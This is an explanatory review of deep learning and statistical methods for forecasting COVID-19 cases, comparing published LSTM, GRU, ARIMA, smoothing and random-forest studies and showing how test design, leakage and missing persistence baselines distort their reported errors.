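The model for day 14 uses only real counts. However, a two-week forecast needs 14 models, and those for later days have slightly fewer training examples. A series of 100 days with a six-day window gives 94 examples for one day ahead but only 81 for two weeks ahead. Ben Taieb and colleagues add that the models are independent of one another, so their forecasts may form a jagged line where a smooth trend would be more accurate.

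A single network can also forecast all the days at once, which Ben Taieb and colleagues call the multiple-output strategy. The LSTM of Chandra and colleagues worked this way, with four outputs for the next four days. The terms vary between papers. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) uses "direct" for its networks, although they produce all forecasts in a single pass.

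An encoder-decoder LSTM can also forecast several days. One LSTM, the encoder, compresses the window into a summary, and a second, the decoder, uses it to generate the forecasts one by one. Cho and colleagues designed the general scheme for translation, where a sentence and its translation often differ in length, and trained it on phrases from a text collection of 348 million words. Their decoder uses each output as an input for the next, so an early error can still spread. Other decoders avoid this, and *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, notes that the decoder's design determines which strategy the network follows.

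The usual advice for nonlinear models is to forecast directly. *Forecasting* explains that recursive forecasts from these models are biased even with unlimited data, because they treat each forecast as certain when computing the next. Suppose the rule is to square the latest value, and tomorrow's value is equally likely to be 9 or 11. The recursive forecast for the following day squares the average, 10, to get 100, but the average of the two possible results, 81 and 121, is 101. ARIMA doesn't have this problem because its forecast is a weighted sum, so using the average value gives the same result as averaging the forecasts from each possible value.

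*Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this advice is too simple. It separates the error that comes from the limits of a model's form from the error that comes from estimating the model with limited data. It shows that applying a nonlinear rule twice can produce a richer rule than fitting a two-step model of the same size, so recursion is sometimes less biased. But recursion can also multiply the error from limited data. In a test with small neural networks on a standard benchmark series, the recursive version was more accurate on average but varied more between runs.

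Green and colleagues also found that recursive forecasting tends to do better when the randomness is in the process itself, and direct forecasting when it is in the measurements. Late reports and backlogs are measurement errors, so this favours direct forecasts of daily COVID-19 cases, although the study did not test case counts. Ben Taieb and colleagues compared the strategies on 111 series from a forecasting competition and found that multiple-output methods did best. They also found that removing seasonal patterns first consistently improved accuracy, which may help with counts that have a strong weekly cycle. However, they used a method based on similar past windows, not a neural network, and earlier comparisons had contradicted one another.

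Chandra and colleagues used both approaches in one paper. They measured their networks' accuracy on four-day forecasts, with all four days predicted at once, and then fed the forecasts back in as inputs to project cases for October and November 2021. Before the end of the second week, the input window contained only earlier forecasts. The four-day errors therefore give little indication of the 60-day projection's accuracy.

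## Comparisons on past national series

More than 150 papers proposed deep learning methods for forecasting COVID-19 infections, and most used an LSTM or one of its variants, according to Kamalov, Rajab and Cherukuri et al. (2022). Researchers usually train several models on a country's published counts and rank them by their error on days held back from training. *Application of Artificial Intelligence-Based Regression Methods in the Problem of COVID-19 Spread* (Musulin, Baressi Šegota and colleagues, 2021), a review of the early work, concluded that AI methods had a clear application in modelling the spread of the disease. The reviewers warned that machine learning needs a lot of data but thought the pandemic was producing enough. However, a model of one country gained only one new value per series per day.

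### Ten countries in early 2020

Shahid, Zameer and Muneeb (2020), in *Predictions for COVID-19 with deep learning models of LSTM, GRU and Bi-LSTM*, tested all five methods described above by forecasting cases, deaths and recoveries in Brazil, China, Germany, India, Israel, Italy, Russia, Spain, the UK and the US. They ranked the models, from best to worst, as Bi-LSTM, LSTM, GRU, SVR and ARIMA. The paper is one of the most cited comparisons, with 683 citations in Scopus.

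Each model was trained on 110 days of data, from 22 January to 10 May 2020, and tested on the next 48 days, to 27 June, according to a table of earlier work in Ismail, Materwala and colleagues (2022), *Automated artificial intelligence-enabled proactive preparedness real-time system*. If a network receives each day's true count before it forecasts the next, it makes 48 one-day forecasts, which is much easier than forecasting all 48 days at once.

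The Bi-LSTM's forecasts of deaths in China had the lowest errors, with an MAE of 0.0070 and an RMSE of 0.0077. An average error of less than a hundredth of a death is not credible, so these figures must be on scaled data. If the scale ran from zero to China's cumulative total of about 4,600 deaths, an MAE of 0.0070 is about 32 deaths. China reported only a handful of deaths during the test period, so repeating the total from 10 May would then have been more accurate. The best $R^2$, 0.9997, was for recoveries in China.

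Shahid and colleagues' results are better evidence of how the models rank than of how accurate they are, because all five used the same data. But later comparisons did not find the same ranking among the neural networks. Ismail and colleagues' table includes a study by Ayoobi and colleagues, who tested one-way and bidirectional versions of LSTM and GRU networks. The ordinary LSTM did best in Australia, over a 62-day test period, and the bidirectional GRU did best in Iran, over 83 days. Shastri and colleagues compared three types of LSTM on month-ahead forecasts for India and the US. The convolutional LSTM, which applies small sliding filters to its inputs, beat the bidirectional and stacked versions.

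The more accurate model can also differ between cases and deaths. Omran and colleagues trained LSTM and GRU networks on data from Egypt, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia for May to December 2020. The LSTM was better for confirmed cases in all three countries, but the GRU was better for deaths in Egypt and Kuwait, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Alternative Time-Series Models for COVID-19 Forecasting in Saudi Arabia*. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because networks that start from different random weights give different forecasts.

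### Cumulative totals and stacked networks

Devaraj and colleagues forecast global cumulative cases, deaths and recoveries using the Johns Hopkins data. They compared ARIMA, a single-layer LSTM, a stacked LSTM and Prophet, a forecasting tool from Facebook. The stacked LSTM had the lowest error, below 2%.

Prophet works differently from the other models. It describes a series as a sum of parts that depend only on the date:

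$$y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + \epsilon_t.$$

Here $g$ is the trend, $s$ covers weekly and yearly cycles, $h$ covers holidays and $\epsilon_t$ is the remainder. The trend can be a series of straight lines or a logistic curve, which rises quickly at first and levels off at a ceiling. Prophet does not take yesterday's count as an input, so a sudden rise affects its forecast only after someone refits the curve. ARIMA and LSTM forecasts change as soon as the new count enters the input window.

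The 2% error is less impressive than it sounds. At the end of August 2020, the world had about 25 million reported cases and was adding about 260,000 a day, so an error of 2% in the total was about two days of growth, or 500,000 cases. Repeating the previous day's total would have missed by only about 1%. An error of 2% would be a better result over a longer horizon, because the total has more time to change. Devaraj and colleagues describe their forecasts as short-term and medium-term.

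ArunKumar and colleagues (2022) compared GRU and LSTM networks with ARIMA and SARIMA on cumulative cases, deaths and recoveries in individual countries. SARIMA adds terms for a repeating cycle to ARIMA, so it can use the count from the same day last week as well as the latest counts. The neural networks were more accurate in most countries, with RMSEs about 40 times lower than ARIMA's, but ARIMA or SARIMA was more accurate in some. A 40-fold difference is surprisingly large, because ARIMA's forecast for tomorrow normally starts from today's count and cannot easily go far wrong in a day. The models may have been doing different tasks, which could explain the difference, and the Kenyan comparison below shows how this can happen.

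*Forecasting COVID-19 Pandemic Using Prophet, ARIMA, and Hybrid Stacked LSTM-GRU Models* (Sah, Surendiran and colleagues, 2022) combines LSTM and GRU layers in a single network to forecast confirmed and active cases in India. It uses data up to 12 December 2020 and projects the next 20 days. The network had a better RMSE and $R^2$ than separate LSTM and GRU networks, a simple recurrent network, linear and polynomial regression, ARIMA and Prophet. Sah and colleagues write that hybrids are commonly known to outperform single models, but that their stacked network needs a large dataset. They had less than a year of Indian data, so the result is some evidence against the idea that scarce data always holds large networks back. The extra layers may not be the reason for the improvement, because a better choice of settings could have had the same effect.

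### Where smoothing and trend lines won

A comparison on Turkish data put the LSTM ahead of ARIMA and Prophet but behind damped Holt-Winters smoothing, a much simpler method. It estimates the current level of the series, $\ell_t$, and its current trend, $b_t$, as weighted averages that favour recent days. The forecast for $h$ days ahead is

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \ell_t + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\, b_t + s_{t+h}.$$

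The last term adjusts for a repeating cycle, such as a weekly one. The damping factor $\phi$, which is between 0 and 1, weakens the trend each day. With a level of 1,000 cases, a trend of 100 a day, $\phi = 0.9$ and no weekly adjustment, the forecasts for the next three days are 1,090, 1,171 and 1,244, and later forecasts level off at 1,900.

Damped smoothing suits an epidemic that is slowing down because it assumes that growth will slow. An LSTM has to learn this from examples, and a series that covers one wave contains only one peak. Damping would make forecasts worse at the start of a wave, when growth speeds up. Whether damped smoothing beats an LSTM may therefore depend on which part of the epidemic the researchers chose for testing.

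*Statistical, machine learning, and deep learning models for COVID-19 forecasting in Kenya* (Kiarie, Mwalili and colleagues, 2025) reviews a comparison by Rustam and colleagues in which exponential smoothing, the family that includes Holt-Winters, also came first. Rustam and colleagues forecast cases, deaths and recoveries over ten days. Linear regression and LASSO, a form of linear regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, came next, while a support vector machine did poorly on every series. The comparison did not include an LSTM, so it shows only that a simple method can beat more flexible ones.

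Kiarie and colleagues also describe a study by Wang and colleagues in which the best model depended on the target. Prophet was best for daily US cases, which had a strong weekly cycle, and ARIMA was better for cumulative cases in Brazil and India.

Ismail and colleagues tried to predict which model would suit which country. Their system divides a country's case curve into equal intervals and draws a straight line across each one. If the counts between the ends lie below the line, the curve is bending upwards, and if they lie above it, the curve is bending downwards. The system then chooses a model according to the overall shape:

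| Shape of the case curve | Model chosen |
|---|---|
| Exponential growth at a constant rate | ARIMA |
| Exponential growth at a varying rate | LSTM or Bi-LSTM |
| Straight line | Linear trend |
| Polynomial curve | Quadratic trend |
| Exponential and then linear growth | Holt's linear trend |
| Exponential growth that levels off | Damped trend |

Ismail and colleagues tested the system on 15 countries and compared it with the best published model for each, including the Bi-LSTM of Shahid and colleagues. Its MAPE was 72.1% lower on average and its RMSE 65.2% lower. These averages cover all the rival models, so they do not give the margin over the Bi-LSTM alone. The results are still evidence against using one network for every country, since the system uses a trend line or a smoothing method for four of the six curve shapes. But a curve can change shape during the forecast. A country whose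 cases have levelled off gets a damped model, which would miss the next wave.

### Random forest in Kenya

Kiarie and colleagues compared six models on 499 days of Kenyan data, from 15 April 2020 to 26 August 2021. The models were ARIMA, SVR, LSTM, GRU, a simple recurrent network (RNN) without gates, and a random forest. They were trained on 80% of the data (about 399 days) and tested on the other 20% (about 100 days), forecasting one day ahead. The four series were total cases, severe cases, critical cases and deaths.

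A random forest averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the training windows into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether yesterday's count was above 9,000. Its forecast is the average outcome of the training windows in the group that matches the current window. Each tree gets a different random sample of the training windows, so averaging the trees cancels some of their errors.

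The random forest had the lowest error on all four series. The table gives each model's MAPE in percent, with the series ordered from largest to smallest.

| Model | Total cases | Severe cases | Critical cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| GRU | 1.54 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 2.57 |
| Simple RNN | 2.32 | 2.38 | 2.87 | 2.09 |
| LSTM | 2.47 | 3.94 | 6.62 | 4.03 |
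| SVR | 26.49 | 17.52 | 6.83 | 2.64 |
| ARIMA | 82.01 | 81.86 | 70.92 | 70.91 |

Kiarie and colleagues checked the differences with the Diebold-Mariano test, which few LSTM papers include. For each day, the test subtracts one model's loss, such as its squared error, from the other's. It then compares the average difference $\bar{d}$ with how much that average would vary by chance:

$$DM = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\hat{\sigma}_d^2 / T}}.$$

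Here $T$ is the number of forecasts and $\hat{\sigma}_d^2$ is an estimate of the variance of the differences, which should allow for similar errors on neighbouring days. A value above about 2.6 or below about −2.6 is significant at the 1% level. For total cases and squared errors, the statistic comparing the random forest with the GRU was 4.9. The random forest's lead over every other model was significant at the 1% level on every series. The test can rule out luck on these 100 or so days, but it cannot show that the random forest would do best in another wave or correct for an unfair comparison.

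There are strong signs that the comparison was unfair to ARIMA. Its settings were $p=4$, $d=1$ and $q=0$, so its forecast for tomorrow is today's count plus a weighted sum of the last four changes. The random forest's average error for total cases was 36, so the series was highly predictable from one day to the next. ARIMA should not have had an average error of 10,917 if it had access to the latest count. Most likely, ARIMA forecast the whole test period from the last day of training, while the other models received the true counts for the previous 30 days before each forecast. Kiarie and colleagues mention the 30-day window only for the other five models. If this explanation is correct, they compared one-day forecasts from those models with ARIMA forecasts up to 100 days ahead.

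SVR's results probably reflect the units of the data. Its error falls steadily from 26% for total cases to under 3% for deaths, although the four series have almost the same shape. The summary statistics show that severe cases are about 48% of total cases at every quartile, and that deaths are 40% of critical cases. What differs is the size of the numbers. Kiarie and colleagues rescaled the data for the neural networks but do not mention doing so for SVR, which used a radial kernel with $\gamma = 10^{-6}$. When every value in a 30-day window of total cases differs by 1,000 from a training window, the kernel's measure of their similarity is

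$$\exp(-10^{-6} \times 30 \times 1{,}000^2) = e^{-30} \approx 10^{-13},$$

so the training window has no influence on the forecast. The deaths series is about a fifteenth of the size, so the equivalent difference is 67 and the similarity is 0.87. SVR could use its training data for deaths but hardly at all for total cases. With rescaled inputs, it might have come close to the neural networks on all four series.

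The four series are nearly multiples of one another, so they also amount to one test of the models rather than four. It is unclear what the series measure. They cannot be raw counts, because the values include fractions, such as a minimum of 146.05 total cases, and the maximum of 21,393 is far below the more than 200,000 cases that Kenya had reported by August 2021. If someone smoothed the data, that would have made one-day forecasts easier.

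The comparison among the neural networks is more reliable, since they shared the same inputs, scaling and layer sizes (100, 50 and 25 units). The LSTM had the highest MAPE of the three on every series. It had about 78,600 weights, the GRU 59,000 and the simple RNN 19,700, and each was trained on fewer than 400 windows. The LSTM may have had too many weights for so little data, but the GRU usually beat the simple RNN despite having three times as many weights, so the number of weights cannot fully explain the LSTM's higher error.

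The random forest averages past outcomes, so it cannot forecast a count above the highest in its training data. Its near-perfect score suggests that the test values stayed almost entirely within that range. In a record wave, such as India's second, its forecasts would have stayed at or below the old peak.

### Dividing the work between ARIMA and an LSTM

Several researchers combined ARIMA with an LSTM instead of choosing between them. The idea is that ARIMA handles the linear part of a series and the LSTM handles whatever is left. ARIMA first produces a forecast $\hat{L}_t$ for each day in the training data. Subtracting it from the actual count gives the residual:

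$$e_t = y_t - \hat{L}_t.$$

The LSTM trains on the series of residuals and learns to forecast the next one, $\hat{e}_t$. The hybrid forecast is the sum

$$\hat{y}_t = \hat{L}_t + \hat{e}_t.$$

If ARIMA forecasts 1,226 cases for tomorrow and the LSTM predicts that this will be 30 too low, the hybrid forecast is 1,256. The hybrid can improve on ARIMA only if ARIMA's residuals contain a pattern. If they are pure noise, the best forecast of the next residual is zero, so the hybrid forecast is the same as ARIMA's. Forecasting several days ahead is harder because the LSTM soon has to use its own estimates in place of observed residuals.

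Mahmud et al. (2025), in *Hybrid ARIMA-LSTM for COVID-19 forecasting*, tested this design on daily cases, recoveries and deaths in Malaysia. They trained the model on data from 4 January to 2 July 2021, validated it on 3 July to 10 August and tested it on 11 August to 18 September. They also published separate forecasts for the last week of the test period. The results below show the RMSE, with the MAPE in brackets.

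| Series | ARIMA | LSTM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily cases | 1,603 (6.6%) | 1,831 (8.1%) | 1,582 (6.4%) |
| Recoveries | 1,994 (8.1%) | 2,878 (11.4%) | 1,993 (8.1%) |
| Deaths | 60.1 (14.4%) | 155.9 (42.1%) | 59.4 (15.3%) |

Mahmud et al. write in their abstract that ARIMA performed poorly and that the LSTM was more accurate, but in their results ARIMA was more accurate on all three series. For deaths, the LSTM's RMSE was more than twice ARIMA's, and its $R^2$ was −2.4, far worse than a constant forecast equal to the test-period average.

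The hybrid barely improved on ARIMA. Its RMSE was 1.3% lower for cases, 1.1% lower for deaths and almost identical for recoveries, while its MAPE for deaths was higher. The MAPE of 6.4% for cases is less good than it looks, because the $R^2$ was 0.31, which means the squared errors were still 69% as large as those of a flat line at the test-period average.

Mahmud et al. found a significant Diebold-Mariano difference only for deaths, where the hybrid beat ARIMA (p = 0.0209). That p-value matches a test on seven forecasts, which suggests that they used only the final week. ARIMA predicted about 225 deaths a day throughout that week, while the reported number ranged from about 292 to 592. The hybrid predicted between 365 and 410, which was closer on most days but still missed most of the variation.

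ARIMA's residuals help explain why deaths were different. Mahmud et al. checked whether the residuals on successive days were correlated. They found a strong correlation for deaths but no sign of one for cases or recoveries, where the LSTM therefore had little to learn. Such correlation is a linear pattern, so a better choice of ARIMA terms might have removed it without a neural network.

Scarce data may explain why the LSTM did badly on its own. It had one layer of 200 units, with about 161,600 weights, and was trained on 180 days of data. Mahmud et al. give its input window as ten days in the text but one day in a table. With a one-day window and a cell state that starts from zero each time, an LSTM would receive no information about earlier days. The ARIMA model for cases had problems too. It differenced the series four times, and six of its 13 coefficients were not significantly different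 from zero. Mahmud et al. did not vary the network size or the series length separately, so their results are consistent with a shortage of data but do not establish it as the cause.

Jain, Agrawal and Mohapatra (2024) reported a more favourable result for an ARIMA-LSTM hybrid, which they tested on total confirmed cases in India, Brazil, Russia and the US. Its MAPE was 2.4%, and it beat separate ARIMA, LSTM, GRU and Prophet models. This error is not comparable with the 6.4% for daily cases in Malaysia, because percentage errors are usually much smaller for running totals.

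### Which rankings recur

The table compares the main studies by target, forecast horizon and best-performing model. It gives the length of the test period where that is known but the forecast horizon is not.

| Study | Target | Horizon | Winner | Persistence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahid and colleagues | Cases, deaths and recoveries in ten countries | 48-day test | Bi-LSTM | No |
| Ayoobi and colleagues | Cases in Australia and Iran | 62-day and 83-day tests | LSTM in Australia, bidirectional GRU in Iran | No |
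| Devaraj and colleagues | Cumulative global cases, deaths and recoveries | Short and medium term | Stacked LSTM | No |
| Rustam and colleagues | Cases, deaths and recoveries | 10 days | Exponential smoothing | No |
| Kiarie and colleagues | Four related series in Kenya | 1 day | Random forest | No |
| Mahmud et al. | Daily cases, recoveries and deaths in Malaysia | 39-day test | ARIMA-LSTM hybrid, narrowly | No |

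The most consistent result is that some form of LSTM or GRU beats ARIMA. This holds in the studies by Shahid, Devaraj, Sah, Kiarie and their respective colleagues, in the Turkish comparison, and in most of the countries that ArunKumar and colleagues studied. Malaysia is a clear exception. The Kenyan result should carry little weight because ARIMA was probably given a much harder task there, as it may have been in other papers that report enormous differences.

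The neural networks did not rank consistently across studies. Bidirectional, stacked, convolutional and ordinary LSTMs each performed best in at least one comparison, as did the GRU. Researchers who introduced a new method tended to find that it performed best, as Sah, Ismail, Jain and Mahmud and their colleagues all did. They had more reason to tune their own model carefully than the models they compared it with, so a small lead for a new design is weak evidence that it is better.

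Simpler methods other than ARIMA sometimes beat neural networks. Damped smoothing beat the LSTM in Turkey, and the random forest beat all three networks in Kenya. Many papers did not include such methods. None of the studies in the table included a persistence baseline, which repeats the latest count, so a neural network that beat ARIMA may have been no more accurate than that baseline.

The length of the training history does not explain which models performed best. Shahid and colleagues' networks ranked first with 110 days of data, while the LSTM did worse than ARIMA in Malaysia with 180 days and worse than a random forest in Kenya with about 400. These studies also differed in their countries, targets, network sizes and test periods, and any of these differences could have hidden a benefit from more data.

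## How test design changes the scores

The main national comparisons lack a persistence baseline, which is a problem because a worthless forecast can score very well on some series. Scores also depend on the choice of test days, which changed one network's error almost sixfold in an experiment on Indian data.

### A forecast of no new cases

Suppose a country has 100,000 reported cases and adds 1,000 a day for 30 days. A persistence baseline applied to cumulative cases predicts that tomorrow's total will equal today's, which means it predicts no new cases. Each forecast is 1,000 too low, but because the totals range from 101,000 to 130,000, the MAPE is only 0.87%.

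The $R^2$ is just as flattering. The squared errors add up to 30 million, and the squared distances of the 30 totals from their average add up to 2,247.5 million:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{30}{2{,}247.5} = 0.987.$$

The size of the daily rise cancels out of this calculation. For any total that rises by the same number every day, persistence scores

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{12}{n^2 - 1}$$

over $n$ test days.

| Test days | $R^2$ of persistence on a steadily rising total |
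|---|---|
| 7 | 0.750 |
| 14 | 0.938 |
| 30 | 0.987 |
| 48 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.999 |

A longer test raises the score even if the forecast is no better. Shahid and colleagues used a 48-day test. If counts rose steadily over a test of that length, an $R^2$ of 0.99 would be slightly below the score for persistence.

Scored on daily cases, the same forecast has a MAPE of 100%, but its MAE stays at 1,000. In a one-day forecast the latest total is already known, so any error in tomorrow's total is also the error in tomorrow's new cases:

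$$\hat{C}_{t+1} - C_{t+1} = (\hat{C}_{t+1} - C_t) - (C_{t+1} - C_t) = \hat{y}_{t+1} - y_{t+1}.$$

Readers can quickly check a published one-day forecast of the cumulative count by comparing its error with the number of new cases a day. In a country with 1,000 new cases a day, a forecast with an MAE of 900 is barely better than predicting no new cases.

Plots can be as misleading as $R^2$. A one-day persistence forecast traces the actual curve shifted one day to the right, which looks like an excellent fit. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, explain that readers notice the small horizontal gap between the curves, but the error is the vertical gap. They also report regularly finding misleading benchmarks outside COVID-19 research, in papers at leading AI conferences, including award-winning papers.

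### Series that barely move

Persistence does even better when a series is flat. China's cumulative deaths rose only from 4,643 on 11 May 2020 (WHO, 2020) to 4,645 on 18 June (WHO, *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19) Situation Report*, 2020). The mainland's own count stayed at 4,634 from 1 June (China Daily, *June 2 daily briefing on novel coronavirus cases in China*) to 29 June (China Daily, *June 30 daily briefing on novel coronavirus cases in China*).

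A forecast that repeated the 11 May figure every day until 18 June would have been off by at most two deaths, unless the count was corrected in between. Shahid and colleagues' low errors on this series are therefore weak evidence of how well their models could forecast an epidemic.

On a flat series, $R^2$ has the opposite fault and can make a forecast with small errors look very poor. Suppose the death total is 4,643 throughout the first half of a test period and 4,645 throughout the second, and a forecast is always five deaths too high. Its MAPE is only 0.11%, but its $R^2$ is −24 because every value is just one death away from the test-period average. The ratio of the model's MAE to that of persistence on the same days is more informative than either score, though it is undefined if the series never changes, because persistence then has no error.

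### An LSTM and persistence on daily counts

Khan, Ali and colleagues (2022), in *Short-Term Prediction of COVID-19 Using Novel Hybrid Ensemble Empirical Mode Decomposition*, compared a persistence forecast with an LSTM and ten other methods. They trained on 259 days of WHO data and tested on the next seven, 8 to 14 November 2020. The table gives the RMSE for three of their series. ETS is a family of exponential smoothing models. The hybrid, their own method, adds a step that splits each series into fast and slow components.

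| Model | Italy, cases | Italy, deaths | France, cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 5,713 | 130 | 31,617 |
| LSTM | 4,874 | 86 | 27,990 |
| ARIMA | 2,712 | 96 | 26,013 |
| ETS | 2,552 | 87 | 31,773 |
| Hybrid | 2,404 | 78 | 23,252 |

The LSTM's error was 15%, 33% and 11% lower than persistence's. These margins are believable, unlike the 40-fold advantages over ARIMA that some papers report. Here, ARIMA beat the LSTM on cases in both countries. But the results in each column come from only one week. This version of persistence was also a weak baseline, because repeating a single day's count for a whole week ignores the weekly reporting cycle. For seasonal series, Hewamalage and colleagues recommend repeating the value from the same point in the last cycle, which for daily cases means the same day of the previous week.

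### Random and chronological splits in India

Chandra and colleagues tested an LSTM, a Bi-LSTM and an encoder-decoder LSTM on both a chronological and a random split of the data. The networks forecast daily cases up to four days ahead for India as a whole and for two of its worst-hit areas, Maharashtra and Delhi. For the chronological split, they trained on 15 April 2020 to 15 May 2021 and tested on 16 May to 27 September 2021. For the random split, they shuffled the data and drew training and test sets of the same sizes. They ran each network 30 times with different starting weights. The table gives the average RMSE, in cases per day, when each network's only input was the series it was forecasting.

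| Network | India, random | India, chronological | Delhi, random | Delhi, chronological | Maharashtra, random | Maharashtra, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 19,734 | 35,540 | 1,568 | 266 | 4,762 | 1,925 |
| Bi-LSTM | 21,058 | 37,948 | 1,628 | 242 | 4,653 | 1,748 |
| Encoder-decoder | 10,732 | 62,595 | 825 | 435 | 2,365 | 1,594 |

For India, the encoder-decoder LSTM had the lowest error on the random split but the highest on the chronological split, which tested forecasts for the period after the training data. The random split alone would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a network to forecast India's cases.

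In Delhi and Maharashtra, the errors were lower on the chronological split. This does not mean that forecasting forwards was easier there, because RMSE is measured in cases and the chronological test period had few of them. In the state totals that Chandra and colleagues list, Delhi gained 276,907 cases between April and May 2021, about 9,000 a day, but only 4,497 between June and September, about 50 a day. Maharashtra's daily gain fell from about 38,000 to 5,200 over the same periods. The random test sets included days from the peaks, when even a good forecast could miss by thousands of cases.

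Delhi's RMSE of 242 is hard to interpret. It is about five times the typical daily count of that summer, although much of the error may come from late May, when the wave was still subsiding. A persistence forecast on the same days would have shown whether 242 was good, but Chandra and colleagues ran no non-neural baseline.

### How overlapping windows leak

Data leakage is training a model on information that a forecaster would not have had. Overlapping windows make leakage almost unavoidable under a random split. Each of the Indian windows had four target days, so if the windows started one day apart, every day was a target in four consecutive windows. About 75% of the data went into training. If Chandra and colleagues shuffled the finished windows before splitting them, the chance that the other three windows containing a given test answer all fell in the test set too was about $0.254^3$,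 or 1.6%. About 98% of the test answers would then also have been training answers, in windows no more than three days away.

The case counts that the network is tested on also appear as inputs in later training windows. A network can do well on such a test by fitting the level of cases in each stretch of the epidemic, without learning anything that would help it forecast the next stretch. A chronological split limits the overlap to the few windows that straddle the cut-off.

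Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the leakage caused by building windows before dividing the data. They trained an LSTM on 1,462 days of temperature records and repeated each set-up ten times. With a chronological 80/20 split, leakage made little difference, and the apparent error ranged from 2.5% higher to 2.6% lower. When the split also included a validation period, the apparent error was up to 5% lower. Leakage had a larger effect in ten-fold cross-validation, which uses each tenth of the series in turn as the test set. There it reduced the apparent error by 3.7% to 20.5%, with the largest reductions for forecasts two and three days ahead.

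The 20.5% figure is rough. In the leaky cross-validation runs, forecasts two days ahead were more accurate than forecasts one day ahead (an RMSE of 1.68 against 1.86), which is odd for temperatures. The supposedly clean runs also used training data from after most of the test periods, so the comparison measures only part of the benefit of using future data.

Some of their preliminary runs are closer to the Indian design. With the same network and 50 rounds of training, errors were 8% to 10% lower on randomly chosen test data than on chronological test data. The difference for India was sixfold. The gap is probably smaller here because temperatures follow a yearly cycle, so four years of records contain several examples of each season. The Indian training data contained one complete wave, and the chronological test began nine days after the peak of a second wave four times as high. The random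 split put days from the decline of that second wave into the training set, which probably explains most of the Indian gap. The overlapping windows probably add to it.

Hewamalage and colleagues cite work by Bergmeir and others showing that random cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict from a fixed number of past values, as long as their errors are not correlated over time. They say the method usually does not suit recurrent networks, because these carry their state forward along the series. An LSTM that resets its state for each six-value window avoids this problem, but its errors must still be uncorrelated. Four-day forecasts issued on successive days don't meet that condition, because the same unexpected changes in case counts affect them. India's two waves also behaved differently, which is another reason to distrust a random split that mixes them.

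### What the neighbouring states added

Chandra and colleagues also gave the networks data from other states. For Delhi, they added Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh and Haryana. For Maharashtra, they added Gujarat, Madhya Pradesh and Uttar Pradesh. For India, they say they used all the states, but their table of network designs lists only four inputs. On the chronological split, the RMSE changed as follows.

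| Network | India alone | India with states | Delhi alone | Delhi with neighbours | Maharashtra alone | Maharashtra with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 35,540 | 13,325 | 266 | 1,693 | 1,925 | 1,983 |
| Bi-LSTM | 37,948 | 9,271 | 242 | 2,021 | 1,748 | 1,886 |
| Encoder-decoder | 62,595 | 15,250 | 435 | 801 | 1,594 | 2,211 |

Using state data cut the forecast error for India by 63% to 76%. For Delhi, using data from neighbouring states made every network's forecasts worse, and the Bi-LSTM's error rose more than eightfold. For Maharashtra, the error rose slightly for two networks and by 39% for the third.

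These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that data from adjacent states "did not have much effect". Chandra and colleagues reason that no network with extra states beat the best one without them, the encoder-decoder LSTM on the random split. But that network's error for India was 10,732, and the Bi-LSTM with state data had a lower error, 9,271, on the chronological split. The two errors come from different test days, so comparing them would be unsound whichever was lower.

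The choice of split reverses the apparent effect of the extra data. For the encoder-decoder LSTM, adding the states' data cut India's error by 76% on the chronological split but doubled it on the random one, from 10,732 to 22,274. On a random split, the network could already estimate most test days from the days before and after them, so the other states' data provided little extra information.

The encoder-decoder LSTM gives the clearest comparison because it had one layer of 32 units both with and without state data. The other two networks went from two layers to one when Chandra and colleagues added the states, so part of their improvement may come from the smaller network. Still, all three improved for India with no increase in training history, which suggests that the short series was not the only cause of the poor results without state data. States peaked up to several weeks apart,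 and data from those already in decline may have helped the networks forecast the national fall. Data from Delhi's neighbours evidently did not improve the forecasts for Delhi, perhaps because Delhi's wave followed a different course.

### Scaling, smoothing and decomposition

Preparing the data can leak information from the test period into training. Chandra and colleagues scaled their counts by the maximum of the whole dataset, including the test period. A forecaster at the end of January 2021 could have used only the first wave's peak, which would have left the second wave far outside the training range. For India, this leak probably had no effect on the chronological test, because the highest count came around 7 May 2021, about a week before the training period ended.

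Smoothing is more treacherous. Let $s_t$ be a seven-day average centred on day $t$. The next value differs from it by

$$s_{t+1} - s_t = \frac{y_{t+4} - y_{t-3}}{7},$$

so the two averages share six of their seven days. Nobody can calculate $s_t$ until the count for day $t+3$ is in, and by then day $t+1$ is two days in the past. A "one-day-ahead" forecast of this series is about a day that is already over, and only one of the seven counts in it is still unknown.

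Averaging each day's count with the previous six makes forecasting easier, even though it doesn't leak future data. A forecast that is 700 cases too low for tomorrow's count is only 100 too low for tomorrow's average, because the other six counts are already known. Errors on smoothed data therefore can't be compared with errors on raw counts. Chandra and colleagues used three-day averages, so their errors would probably have been larger on raw counts.

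Hewamalage and colleagues warn that decomposing a whole series before splitting it can also leak information from the test period into training. Khan and colleagues' method is an example. Its first step separates the daily counts into components by drawing curves through the peaks and troughs, and its last step compares the forecasts with the final week. Components near the end of the training period can therefore depend on what happened in the test week. However, the leak may have had little effect on their forecasts. According to their formula, the hybrid subtracts only the average of some components, a constant of about 29 cases in France, and then fits ETS. Subtracting 29 cases from counts in the tens of thousands seems unlikely to have reduced the RMSE from 31,773 to 23,252, unless it led the software to select a different smoothing model.

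### Choosing the winner after the event

A chronological split keeps a test fair only if the researcher doesn't use the test period to make choices. Ismail and colleagues used 70% of their data for training and 30% for validation, with no separate test set. They tried many settings for each model, including 121 combinations for Holt's linear trend, a smoothing method, and ten degrees for a polynomial trend, and kept those with the lowest MAPE. They also chose the model based on the shape of a country's curve, which they classified before splitting the data. If they tuned the models on the same 30% they used to calculate the published errors, as their description implies, those errors are too low.

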